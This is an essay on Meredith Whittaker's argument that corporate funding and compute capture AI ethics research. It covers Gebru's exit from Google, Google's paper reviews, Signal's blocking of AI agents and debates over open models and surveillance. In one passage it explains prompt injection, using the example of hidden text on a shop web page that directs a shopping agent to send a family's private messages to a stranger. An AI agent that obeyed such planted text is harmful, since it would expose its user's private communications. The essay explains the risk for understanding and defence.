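# Meredith Whittaker's argument that industry capture hollows out AI ethics research

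## Whittaker and the state of AI ethics research by 2021

Meredith Whittaker is the president of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, and a prominent critic of the tech industry's hold on artificial intelligence. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), a six-page essay in the magazine *interactions*, she argued that modern AI depends on the data and computing power of a few large companies, which lets them shape what others learn about AI and the industry. Many researchers in AI ethics, the academic and corporate study of AI's harms, fairness and social effects, depend on these companies.

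Two terms are central to Whittaker's argument. *Capture* is a state in which those who should scrutinise an industry come to depend on it and serve its interests. This can happen without anyone intending it. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grants, for example, may criticise the company less even if nobody there asks. *Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. It requires many specialised chips, which few universities can afford, so researchers who need a lot of it may have to get it from the companies they study.

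### From Google to Signal

Whittaker spent most of her career inside the industry she criticises. She worked at Google for 13 years and left in 2019, according to Inside Telecom's *Former Google AI researcher to join FTC*. She founded the company's Open Research group while there and co-founded M-Lab, a platform that measures internet performance around the world and publishes the data.

In 2017 Whittaker and Kate Crawford set up the AI Now Institute at New York University to study the social effects of AI. Both kept their company posts, Whittaker at Google and Crawford at Microsoft Research. The *AI Now 2017 Report*, by Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), lists Whittaker at both Google Open Research and the university. The *AI Now Report 2018*, from December 2018, still lists her Google affiliation and Crawford's Microsoft one.

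By then Whittaker was in open conflict with her employer, Google. Staff had spent part of 2018 opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning. That November, thousands of employees walked out over the company's treatment of women, after the *New York Times* revealed a $90 million payoff to a departing executive accused of sexual harassment. Whittaker helped organise the walkout, as Silicon Republic's *Signal appoints former Google agitator Meredith Whittaker as president* (2022) recounts.

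After Google, Whittaker was a research professor at New York University and AI Now's faculty director. In November 2021, as her essay came out, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, made her a senior adviser on AI. The FTC hired two of her AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, at the same time. Whittaker had sat on Signal's board since 2020, and on 12 September 2022 she became its president, a new post. Her announcement, *A Message from Signal's New President* (2022), linked AI to what she calls the surveillance business model, in which companies earn money by collecting data about people and selling advertisers access to predictions made from it.

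### Who paid for AI Now

Whittaker's argument that company money bends research invites questions about the funding of her own institute, AI Now. The institute credited the MacArthur Foundation with supporting its 2017 report, and in October of that year the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a post there on AI and civil rights. Rodrigo Ochigame reported in The Intercept that Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company DeepMind had also partially funded AI Now. He described the arrangement as common, citing a Microsoft grant that had launched Data & Society, another research institute in the field.

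Since mid-2022 the AI Now Institute has operated as an independent organisation funded by foundation grants, and it no longer takes money from corporate donors. In its funding statement, the institute mentions corporate funders and affiliates, "past or present", without naming any, and maintains that none of them ever dictated its topics or findings. Whittaker remains its chief adviser.

If Google's money compromises research, AI Now's early reports are open to the same suspicion, and Whittaker was drawing a Google salary when she co-wrote them. An assurance that funders never dictated anything would not remove that suspicion, because capture as defined above doesn't require dictation. Yet AI Now's 2017 report called on core public institutions to stop using "black box" algorithms until someone had worked out how to make them safe and fair, a demand one wouldn't expect from a captured institute.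 Whittaker's record puts her in a good position to describe how the industry handles its critics, but it is also hard to reconcile with any version of the argument in which company money reliably buys silence.

### A young field with corporate sponsors

AI ethics research was less than a decade old in 2021. In the *Wired* report *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) traces much of it to a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that first met in 2014. Moritz Hardt, one of the founders, remembers that colleagues "thought it was silly to work on this", because the common view was that humans were biased and algorithms weren't. In 2016 the workshop sold out a hall at New York University's law school, with Google and Microsoft as its only corporate sponsors. By 2019 it had helped create a full conference, and DeepMind, Spotify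 and Twitter had joined the sponsors.

Most of the early work was mathematical. Researchers looked for fairness metrics, numerical measures of how a system treats different groups, and for ways of debiasing, or making technical changes to even out that treatment. One metric, statistical parity, requires a system to approve the same share of each group. Another, calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing for every group, so among people given a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% in each group should repay.

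These measures can conflict. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people and makes no mistakes, but its approval rates are 60% and 40%, so it fails statistical parity. To approve 50% of each group, it would have to turn away ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who wouldn't, and calculation can't settle whether that would be fairer.

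Other researchers asked who owns and controls AI, and face analysis illustrates how their approach differed from debiasing. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published Gender Shades, a study of commercial services, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. A debiasing researcher would respond by collecting more balanced training photographs. Someone interested in control would ask who buys such a service, whether the police may use it on people who never agreed to it, and who has the power to forbid it, questions that remain even if the service works equally well on every face.

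This division cut across companies and universities. Many academics attended the 2016 workshop, but according to Simonite there was little talk there of economic pressure or structural racism. Google's Ethical AI team moved from narrow technical work to asking whether some AI should be off limits. It helped persuade the company to restrict its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, which cost Google some revenue. Microsoft reacted calmly to Gender Shades. A product manager questioned Gebru about it, and her laboratory put the press coverage on its homepage.

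Still, the field depended unusually heavily on the industry. Independent experts in chemicals or mining are suspicious of company-funded research on pollution, whereas company researchers were central to the study of AI's harms. Jobs outside the industry were scarcer and paid much less.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Two years later she began a paper on large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several colleagues. These models are AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Google's search engine already used one, BERT.

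"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" contained no new experiments. It surveyed known problems with large language models, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised from a draft. Training the models uses a lot of electricity, and the benefits go mostly to wealthy organisations while climate change hits poorer communities hardest. The training datasets are too large to check, so abusive language gets in. Companies put effort into systems that manipulate language profitably, at the expense of research on systems that might understand it or that need less data. Fluent text also makes it easy to fool people. An academic who read the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

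In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru's manager was allowed only to read the objections aloud to her, and she wrote a six-page reply. On 1 December she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process in future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a transition period. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email to the list as conduct unfit for a manager.

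Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave the company's account in a message to staff, which Platformer published in full alongside Gebru's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it was submitted before reviewers could respond. He said the reviewers found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. By his account, Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google would not meet them and accepted "her decision to resign".

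Gebru disputes nearly all of this. She told NPR (2020) that she "obviously didn't" resign. In her email to colleagues, she wrote that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before the writing began and had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment. She also wrote that for two months she had heard nothing from those staff except requests for updates. Both accounts of the timing could be true, since telling staff about a project early is different from giving them a finished draft. She had offered to leave under certain conditions, and Google chose the day she left.

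Dean's complaint about the paper's literature review is the weakest part of Google's case. The paper had 128 references, and the conference's reviewers accepted it. The draft mentioned work on efficiency and bias but argued that this work fell short. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

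Simonite could not establish who had decided to quash the paper, or why. One employee told him that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams at Google. Gebru had also fought management for two years over its treatment of women and Black staff, and she told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper". The case is therefore poor evidence that a researcher can lose a job solely for criticising a product. Neither side disputes that managers ordered the withdrawal of a critical paper about a commercially important technology and would not tell its authors who had judged it.

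By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest over Gebru's exit. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying that she had taken confidential documents out of the company; according to Simonite's sources, she had been using a script to collect her own notes on alleged discrimination. Dean later apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's exit, but not for the decision about the paper. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 Google grant. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute outside the industry. Whittaker read the episode as a message to anyone who wanted to do critical research: "We're not going to tolerate it."

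### "Strike a positive tone"

On 23 December 2020, three weeks after Gebru's exit, the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin showed that Google had resisted other papers besides hers. That year the company had added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual check for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on any of dozens of subjects, including face analysis, the oil industry, China and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, officials had asked authors not to portray the company's technology negatively.

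The best-documented case is a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube shows its users. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding "from the real challenges". The draft had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google products. Another paper covered language models that leak personal and copyrighted text from their training data. Its authors cut a passage on the legal risks after the company's review.

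Dave and Dastin could not determine whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through the same review. Their three cases also don't show how common such edits were. Dean counted more than 200 Google papers on responsible AI in the preceding year, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them were similarly edited, or how many projects researchers dropped to avoid trouble. The cases do document a milder form of control than dismissal, in which papers were published but readers had no way of knowing what was missing.

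### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Gebru and her colleagues were company employees, and employers commonly vet what their staff publish. University researchers on public grants should be better protected, so a programme announced in 2019 drew criticism. ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness* reported that the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, and Amazon had each agreed to commit up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. Amazon was selling AI services of the kind the grants would examine.

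Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* that organisations working to make AI fair must have public funding, and that governments should make companies share their data with independent researchers. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported the National Science Foundation's reply to criticism of its partnership with Amazon. The agency said that Amazon would have no part in choosing the grant winners, that Amazon staff could advise a project only if the grant holders agreed, and that the results would be open to everyone. It also argued that such partnerships bring real-world problems and industry expertise to university researchers.

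Those rules address a sponsor's favoritism in choosing grantees, but not its influence over the choice of subject. The NSF's 2021 call offered about $7.6 million in grants of $600,000 to $1 million. The NSF wanted AI systems that the public would "readily" accept. It required a lead investigator with computer science expertise, and every project had to "show computational innovation". The listed topics ranged from detecting bias to explaining a system's decisions, and none concerned who owns the systems or the data. A scholar who wanted to study Amazon's power over AI would have struggled to write an eligible proposal.

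It is difficult to say how much of that was Amazon's doing. The agency also invited social scientists to take part, asked for proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict one another, and acknowledged that choosing between metrics "goes beyond the technology domain". Its computing and social science directorates ran the programme jointly, and might well have written much the same call without Amazon.

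## What Whittaker argues, in 2021 and as president of Signal

In her 2021 essay, Whittaker argues that AI advanced in the 2010s because a few companies could apply older methods with enormous amounts of data and compute. University researchers who want to do prestigious work therefore need those companies' resources. In her account, this dependence rewards questions that suit the companies and discourages dissent. Companies also support their mildest critics and promote technical fixes, which shuts out people who study power. As a result, she argues, the public and regulators lack knowledge they need to control the industry.

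To support parts of her argument, Whittaker can cite published papers for the technical history, formal ties between companies and universities, and the cases of a few researchers whose employers punished them. But she infers that similar pressures act on professors, that companies fund mild critics to weaken criticism, and that the public loses important knowledge as a result.

### Old methods, more data

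Whittaker's main technical example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that recognises objects in photographs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the photographs, against 26% for the runner-up. Because researchers had worked on neural networks for decades, Whittaker credits AlexNet's success to its data and computing power. She repeated the point in a later thread about a *New York Times* explainer, writing that the techniques dated from the 1980s and that 2012 brought no new "single idea". The blog post *the NYT AI explainer misses the point* quotes the thread.

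AlexNet is good evidence that an old method can improve dramatically with more data and compute. It is weaker evidence of corporate control, because its creators worked at the University of Toronto and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, using photographs that other academics had collected and labelled. Whittaker's argument depends more on the period that followed, when companies could use the same approach on a scale that universities couldn't match.

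### Universities and Stanford's "foundation models"

Scientists build their reputations on results that impress colleagues. If the most impressive results require a company's data or computers, an ambitious researcher has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a summary of the essay, lists some of the ties Whittaker describes: company-sponsored PhD programmes, company offices on campus, and the National Science Foundation's fairness programme with Amazon. She is also suspicious of a US commission's call to widen access to AI research, because technology executives sat on the commission.

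Her most pointed academic example is Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in 2021. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Whittaker considers the term a rebranding of large language models, which Gebru and others had criticised. In her view, the new name, coming from a prestigious university, made a controversial corporate technology sound like something everyone else should build on.

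The Stanford researchers did discuss the technology's dangers. More than 100 of them published a joint paper on foundation models, a term that isn't just a synonym for language models, since it also covers models that work with images. According to *Is AI becoming inbred?*, an article in an AI newsletter, the paper warned that the models could amplify bias, expose personal details or help someone generate fake news. But a researcher can warn about these problems and still assume that companies will go on building the models, and Whittaker wants to challenge that assumption. Stanford's centre is a clear example of the research agenda she objects to. It is harder to know whether its researchers chose that agenda because they depended on companies, since many computer scientists would have found the models interesting anyway.

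### The cost of dissent

Most of Whittaker's evidence that companies punish criticism concerns their own employees. She cites Gebru's exit from Google and the Reuters report on managers who asked authors for a positive tone. A company that dislikes a tenured professor's work can usually only withhold money, data or an invitation to collaborate.

Whittaker extends the argument to universities by arguing that academics anticipate objections. A professor who has watched Google part with Gebru may drop a critical project before anyone objects to it. This is plausible but hard to detect, because a researcher who avoids a subject out of fear publishes the same papers as one who was never interested in it. Individual cases therefore can't establish how common the fear is.

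### "Weakest critics" and bias bounties

The sociologist Antonio Casilli circulated long passages of the essay, including its harshest passage on AI ethics. In it, Whittaker writes that companies neutralise criticism partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics". By these critics she means institutions and coalitions that treat the industry's power as an abstract question of governance and take the industry's present form for granted.

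She has a similar complaint about technical remedies such as bias bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find unfair behaviour in its software, much as it might pay them to find security flaws. Twitter ran one in 2021 for the tool that cropped users' photographs. An entrant might show that the tool tended to cut out people with darker skin, and Twitter could then change the code. Nobody in the contest would have reason to ask why one company decides what hundreds of millions of people see. Whittaker argues that such schemes make elite engineers the judges of bias and exclude scholars without computer science training, even those who understand racial inequality or the economics of the industry better than the engineers do.

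At least one programme shows the exclusion, since the fairness programme that Amazon co-funded required a lead investigator with computing expertise. The motive is more doubtful, because a company might pay for fairness research to deflect criticism or because its customers want a product that works on everyone, and the grants could look identical. The argument also risks being circular. If accepting a company's money is enough to make someone a weak critic, no example could count against the claim, not even the early work of Whittaker's own institute.

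### The Cold War parallel

During the Cold War, the US military paid for a large share of university science. Whittaker argues that it used this position to shape what academics studied, and that its influence served to "punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency".

One of her cases is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which opponents called "Star Wars". In 1985 the programme's science office began an aggressive campaign to recruit university researchers. It received about 3,000 inquiries and described the response as "immediate and overwhelming". On the treatment of critics, Whittaker cites a 1986 newspaper report of an official seeking like-minded scientists for the programme, and a 1992 report of the Army accusing an SDI critic of falsifying his credentials.

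Other researchers have compared technology companies with cigarette makers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of the industry's role in language research, mentions both this comparison, which it credits to Abdalla and Abdalla, and Whittaker's comparison with the military. Whittaker's suits her argument better, because the military funded entire disciplines and much of the science it paid for was sound, whereas tobacco companies were defending a product against evidence that it killed people. A funder can steer a field by choosing what to fund, without corrupting any single result.

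But many scientists fought SDI. The recruitment campaign helped provoke a National Pledge of Non-Participation, whose signatories refused the programme's money. Physicists had depended on the military for decades and could still organise against it, so dependence evidently doesn't rule out dissent. In one respect, though, Whittaker's argument may be stronger today than the parallel suggests, because a physicist could assess much of SDI from published science, whereas someone studying a company's recommendation system often needs data that only the company has.

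### Naming capture and organising

Whittaker doesn't expect companies to solve the problem themselves. "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue," she said in a remark reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Critics raise alarm over Big Tech's most powerful tools*. Google's limits on face recognition showed that "never" is too strong, but her remedy doesn't depend on companies always choosing revenue.

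Whittaker wants scholars, advocates and policymakers to speak openly about industry capture and to examine the compromises behind their own work. She expects this to be uncomfortable, because academics and company researchers move in the same circles and help one another's careers. She also encourages academics and tech workers to organise to protect each other from retaliation.

Organising is more promising than naming the dependence, because a company would find it much harder to drop a whole field whose graduates it wants to hire than to drop one troublesome professor. A laboratory that admits it needs a company's computers will still need them. Gebru's new institute tried to replace the industry money. It started with $3.7 million from foundations including MacArthur and Ford, according to Biometric Update, and Gebru planned to approach other philanthropies if its research antagonised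 a donor.

### From advertising to AI

Since joining Signal, Whittaker has said more about how the companies came to hold so much data and compute. At TechBBQ, a technology conference in Copenhagen, in August 2026, she traced AI back to the advertising model of the 1990s. A website funded by advertising earns more if it can predict what each visitor will buy, so it has a reason to collect data about visitors and to build the computers that process it. By 2012 the companies that had done this most successfully were well placed to exploit neural networks. In her thread on the *New York Times* explainer, Whittaker wrote that AI also gave them profitable new uses for the surveillance data they already had.

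Whittaker's argument as president of Signal repeats the essay's claim about concentrated resources and adds an explanation of where they came from. In 2021 she was mainly concerned with what researchers could find out about the industry, but her later argument would apply even if every university were independent. If AI makes personal data more valuable, companies have a stronger reason to collect it whether or not anyone studies them.

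The history explains the companies' wealth and data centres better than it explains the training data for their newest models. Companies train large language models mainly on books, websites and other text, much of it published openly. A record of which shoes someone clicked on helps sell advertisements but contributes little to a model's ability to write an essay.

### AI agents and private messages

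Whittaker's recent warnings mostly concern AI agents, systems that independently carry out tasks for a person, using other programs and accounts. Signal's end-to-end encryption scrambles each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Signal itself can't read what passes through its servers. But both phones must display the message in readable form, and an agent with access to the screen can read it there without breaking the encryption.

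Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has predicted that Microsoft's Copilot will be able to do a user's Christmas shopping by following the family's group chats. According to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, Whittaker replied that Copilot would need her credit card, browser, calendar, home address and Signal account, and permission to message her siblings. She said that would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

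Such an agent would also be a tempting target for attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, a toy shop's web page could contain invisible text that tells a shopping agent to copy the family's messages to a stranger. Agents do have this weakness, but Whittaker's view that it is the most likely first route into encrypted messaging is a forecast.

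Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, reported Whittaker's view that companies have spent so much on AI infrastructure that they must keep reassuring investors, so they rush out products that bypass their own security teams. By "existential" she means a threat to Signal and other apps. She disputes predictions of an AI apocalypse, as Mohan (2026) reported in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replied that its AI features work only when users choose them and that its assistant can't read messages unless someone sends them to it. That is a reasonable answer about Meta's assistant, but it doesn't help Signal with agents that Apple, Google or Microsoft build into the devices it runs on.

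Signal has begun to act on the warning. In *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'*, Starks (2026) reported on 20 November that the app would by default stop Siri AI and Gemini from taking screenshots of chats. Signal had already blocked Microsoft's Recall, which regularly saves pictures of a computer's screen, in May 2025. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the new block on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and confirmed that Apple and Google had released features that can read the contents of apps.

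The block has large gaps. It doesn't cover Signal's Mac app, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), and the person at the other end of a chat can still expose a user who has every protection switched on. Users can also turn the block off, and SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) reported that Signal admits it lacks robust tools for keeping agents out. Signal wants a simple way for developers to opt out of AI access (Shanklin, *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, 2026), which only the makers of the operating systems can provide.

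Signal therefore depends on Apple and Google to provide the means of keeping them out. This resembles a researcher needing a company's computers to study that company, but it isn't capture, because Signal hasn't come to serve the two companies' interests. The harm to private communication is new here and has little to do with academic research.

### Open AI and concentrated power

Companies now give some of their AI away, which is an obvious objection to Whittaker's argument. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned during training. Whittaker, David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West first examined AI's openness in *Open (For Business)* (2023), which found that "open" was often a marketing term. They developed the argument in *Nature* in 2024, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

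Widder, Whittaker and West examined the models, data, labour, software frameworks and compute that an AI system requires. They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect a system, reuse it and build on it, but they conclude that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". A start-up that downloads a free model still needs computers to run it on and customers to sell to, and it may end up renting the computers from the same companies it hoped to escape.

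In *Open Source*, a February interview, Whittaker (2026) was more specific about what a free model doesn't change. Large companies keep their distribution networks and economies of scale, and they set the standards and tools that others use. She also named practical advantages of open models. For example, a factory can run one on its own machines and keep its data confidential. Signal uses a small open model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them, and the pictures never leave the phone. She said that large language models are too large to run that way. This is true of the most capable ones, but phones have run smaller language models for several years.

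The argument about open AI applies the essay's claim about concentrated resources to a remedy that the essay didn't examine in detail. It is convincing about markets but less so about research. A scholar who can download a model can test it for bias without the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut off access if the results are embarrassing. Open models could therefore loosen the hold on researchers that Whittaker described in 2021, even if the same companies remain in charge of the industry.

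### Signal as an alternative

Signal is Whittaker's practical answer to the surveillance business model. The app belongs to a non-profit foundation that Moxie Marlinspike and Brian Acton set up in 2018. Signal relies on donations and sells no advertising, so it has no commercial reason to collect data about its users. Its code is open source, and outside security experts regularly check it. Whittaker thinks other organisations should have to explain why they don't work the same way.

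Signal shows that a widely used service can operate without surveillance, but it has still relied on the tech industry's money. Acton gave Signal's foundation its initial $50 million after making his fortune by co-founding WhatsApp and selling it to Facebook. In 2024 the foundation took in about $29.4 million and spent $38 million. With that deficit, Signal has to worry about its donors too, although donors who want private messaging to exist conflict less with its purpose than advertisers who want data would.

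Signal's funding model would also be difficult to copy in AI. Its annual budget is tiny compared with what the largest companies spend on data centres, and its users' phones do much of the computing. Donations can pay for a messaging app and for researchers who criticise the industry, but they are unlikely to cover the compute that Whittaker says those researchers lack.

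## What critics and allies answer

Few of Whittaker's critics deny that a handful of companies control most of the money, data and compute in AI. They disagree with her about whether this concentration ruins the research, who else could pay for it, whether AI depends on surveillance and how dangerous the technology is.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

The legal scholar Bietti argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), before Whittaker's essay appeared, that companies can exploit ethics without making it worthless. She accepted that technology companies engage in "ethics washing", a shallow show of good behaviour that helps them avoid regulation. But she thought the backlash had turned into "ethics bashing", in which critics treat ethics as if it consisted of company ethics boards and voluntary codes.

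Bietti thinks ethics bashers misunderstand moral philosophy when they see it as a communications strategy, a substitute for political organising, or ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions. She considers it a way of inquiring that people can use to compare policies and question any practice, including a company's.

Suppose a city has to decide whether its police may use face recognition. The company selling the system points to its ethics board, and a critic points out who pays the board. The city still has to judge whether catching more burglars would justify scanning everyone who walks past a camera, which neither point settles. That judgment takes moral reasoning, whoever pays for it. Whittaker relies on moral reasoning too, since her objection to surveillance is a moral one.

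Harcourt (2026) warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that people who criticise AI can obscure their own responsibility for the values and behaviour it embodies. For example, a chatbot that insults women learned to do so from text that people wrote.

Whittaker could reply that she objects only to the conditions under which people are paid to do moral reasoning, not to the reasoning itself. That reply is reconstructed from her essay, but some of her allies have developed a similar one. In *Economies of Virtue*, a collection that cites the essay, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that AI ethics does nothing, and say that industry support has "unquestionably" enabled a lot of good, independent scholarship. They worry about how ethics circulates. A scholar's work attracts a company grant or a job offer, the university gains money and prestige, and the company gains a reputation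 for caring. The exchange continues only while the scholar's conclusions have limited effects on the business. When Gebru's work challenged Google's business, they argue, her position there disappeared.

Whittaker's argument explains how a field can produce good papers and change little, but it is too simple as a general rule. Google's limits on face recognition show that companies accept some costly ethical constraints, and the argument doesn't predict how many. It also explains little about philosophers who take no company money. Bietti's defence of ethics as a subject and Whittaker's complaint about its funding can both be right.

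### The case for working with companies

Researchers who refuse to work with companies may know less about them, because outsiders rarely see a company's training data, internal tests or reasons for releasing a product. Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside companies, including Gebru's work at Microsoft and Google. Whittaker herself told Phan and colleagues that her years at Google gave her knowledge that academics mostly can't get, and that she had directed significant Google money to critical research outside the company.

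Insiders may also change how companies build AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. These workers had become more aware of possible harms, and checking for harms had become a more routine and professional job. More companies used toolkits and guidelines, and workers had begun to consult people outside the company, including users and data labelers. But many workers still lacked training and support from their managers, and the tools often didn't fit the products they were building.

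Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which is a reason for caution, although its attention to unsupportive managers suggests it wasn't written to flatter the industry. The type of evidence is a larger problem. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can establish that staff fill in more checklists and worry more about bias, but not that fewer people are unfairly refused loans. The review is therefore decent evidence that collaboration changes working practices, but weak evidence that it protects the public.

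Whittaker answered the case for insiders in an interview with Phan and Jathan Sadowski, where she described inside critics as part of a "containment strategy". A company gives someone like her a platform but no power over decisions. It can then say it consulted its critics and do what it had already planned. She thinks Microsoft Research serves a similar purpose.

Whittaker's example is Project Maven, Google's drone contract with the Pentagon. By 2018 she had been warning Google about AI for some time, and she believes executives already knew the arguments. She wrote an open letter against the contract that gathered thousands of signatures. Google flew her to its headquarters to debate executives three times in one day, so that staff in every time zone could watch. The company eventually gave up the contract, which she credits to organised workers rather than the quality of anyone's reasoning.

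Maven is also evidence for the other side, because the people who stopped it were Google employees. Google could have ignored the same letter from a professor. So the case supports working inside a company when colleagues are willing to act together, but is weaker support for being a lone adviser there.

University researchers who take company money lack both an employee's power and full independence. Whittaker recalled that Google's policy staff commonly funded friendly academics and helped shape their papers, then put a convenient finding in an executive's speech to European officials. She named no papers, so nobody can check the claim from her account. Corinne Cath and Os Keyes, whose chapter in the same collection covers their time as doctoral students, write that in their experience companies influenced which criticisms seemed acceptable but didn't dictate the content of research.

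### Does AI need surveillance?

The obvious weak point in Whittaker's claim that AI grew out of the surveillance business model is that a company can now build and sell a language model without tracking anyone. It can train the model on public, licensed or computer-generated text and charge a subscription. In 2025 the non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners released a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size, so it was behind the best models but still usable.

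Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, has gone further with Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. The user's device encrypts each question, and the server decrypts it inside a sealed part of the processor, designed so that even the server's operator can't inspect it. The app can check which software is running there. If this works as intended, Marlinspike's company can't build advertising profiles from conversations.

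In her February 2026 interview, Whittaker criticised a similar arrangement at WhatsApp. She said WhatsApp sends data away for processing and still calls the service end-to-end encrypted because it counts its own server as one of the ends, which she called "messy and dishonest". She has not criticised Confer itself, but she could object to it on the same grounds, since its users have to trust the maker of the processor, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken into sealed processors. Still, a chatbot that makes snooping difficult and lets users check its software is very different from one that stores every conversation.

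She could also say that Confer is an exception and that most companies are heading the other way. This second reply, another reconstruction, has better support:

- OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said that advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers, but it does use the subject of a conversation to choose advertisements.
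- Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertising since December 2025, except in some regions, including the European Union.
- Google puts advertisements in the AI answers of its search engine.
- Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

The pressure is easy to understand, because every answer uses some of a company's compute and the great majority of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, which could interest advertisers.

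Whittaker is wrong if she means that AI can't exist without surveillance, since Confer and EleutherAI's model are counterexamples. She has a stronger case that companies which already depend on advertising will use AI to collect more data, and OpenAI, which did not start as an advertising company, has now moved toward advertising. Subscriptions have slowed this down but not prevented it. This has little bearing on research, however, because a company that sells only subscriptions can still withhold data from a critic.

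### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Many AI researchers and company leaders think Whittaker misjudges the largest danger, which they believe is that AI systems could escape human control and do enormous harm. In an October 2026 interview with the BBC's Megha Mohan, she said such predictions had no scientific basis and called them fanciful stories told by alarmist boys. She said the risk is very real but comes from people using AI irresponsibly.

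She has also objected to the idea on moral grounds for years. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argued that talk of existential risk implies waiting until the most privileged people are in danger. She said these systems are already harming low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people.

Whittaker gave the BBC the example of a chatbot that nearly started a war. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which relayed a CNN report, an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot to examine the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly suggested that the ship was smuggling nuclear material, and the military prepared to respond. Whittaker said no such system could count as superintelligent, and Gebru and Bender drew a similar lesson in the Guardian. However,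 Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified the incident.

If the report is accurate, it is an excellent example of careless use, but it is a weak argument against the people she is criticising, because a system can misread a cargo list and still be very capable at something else. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

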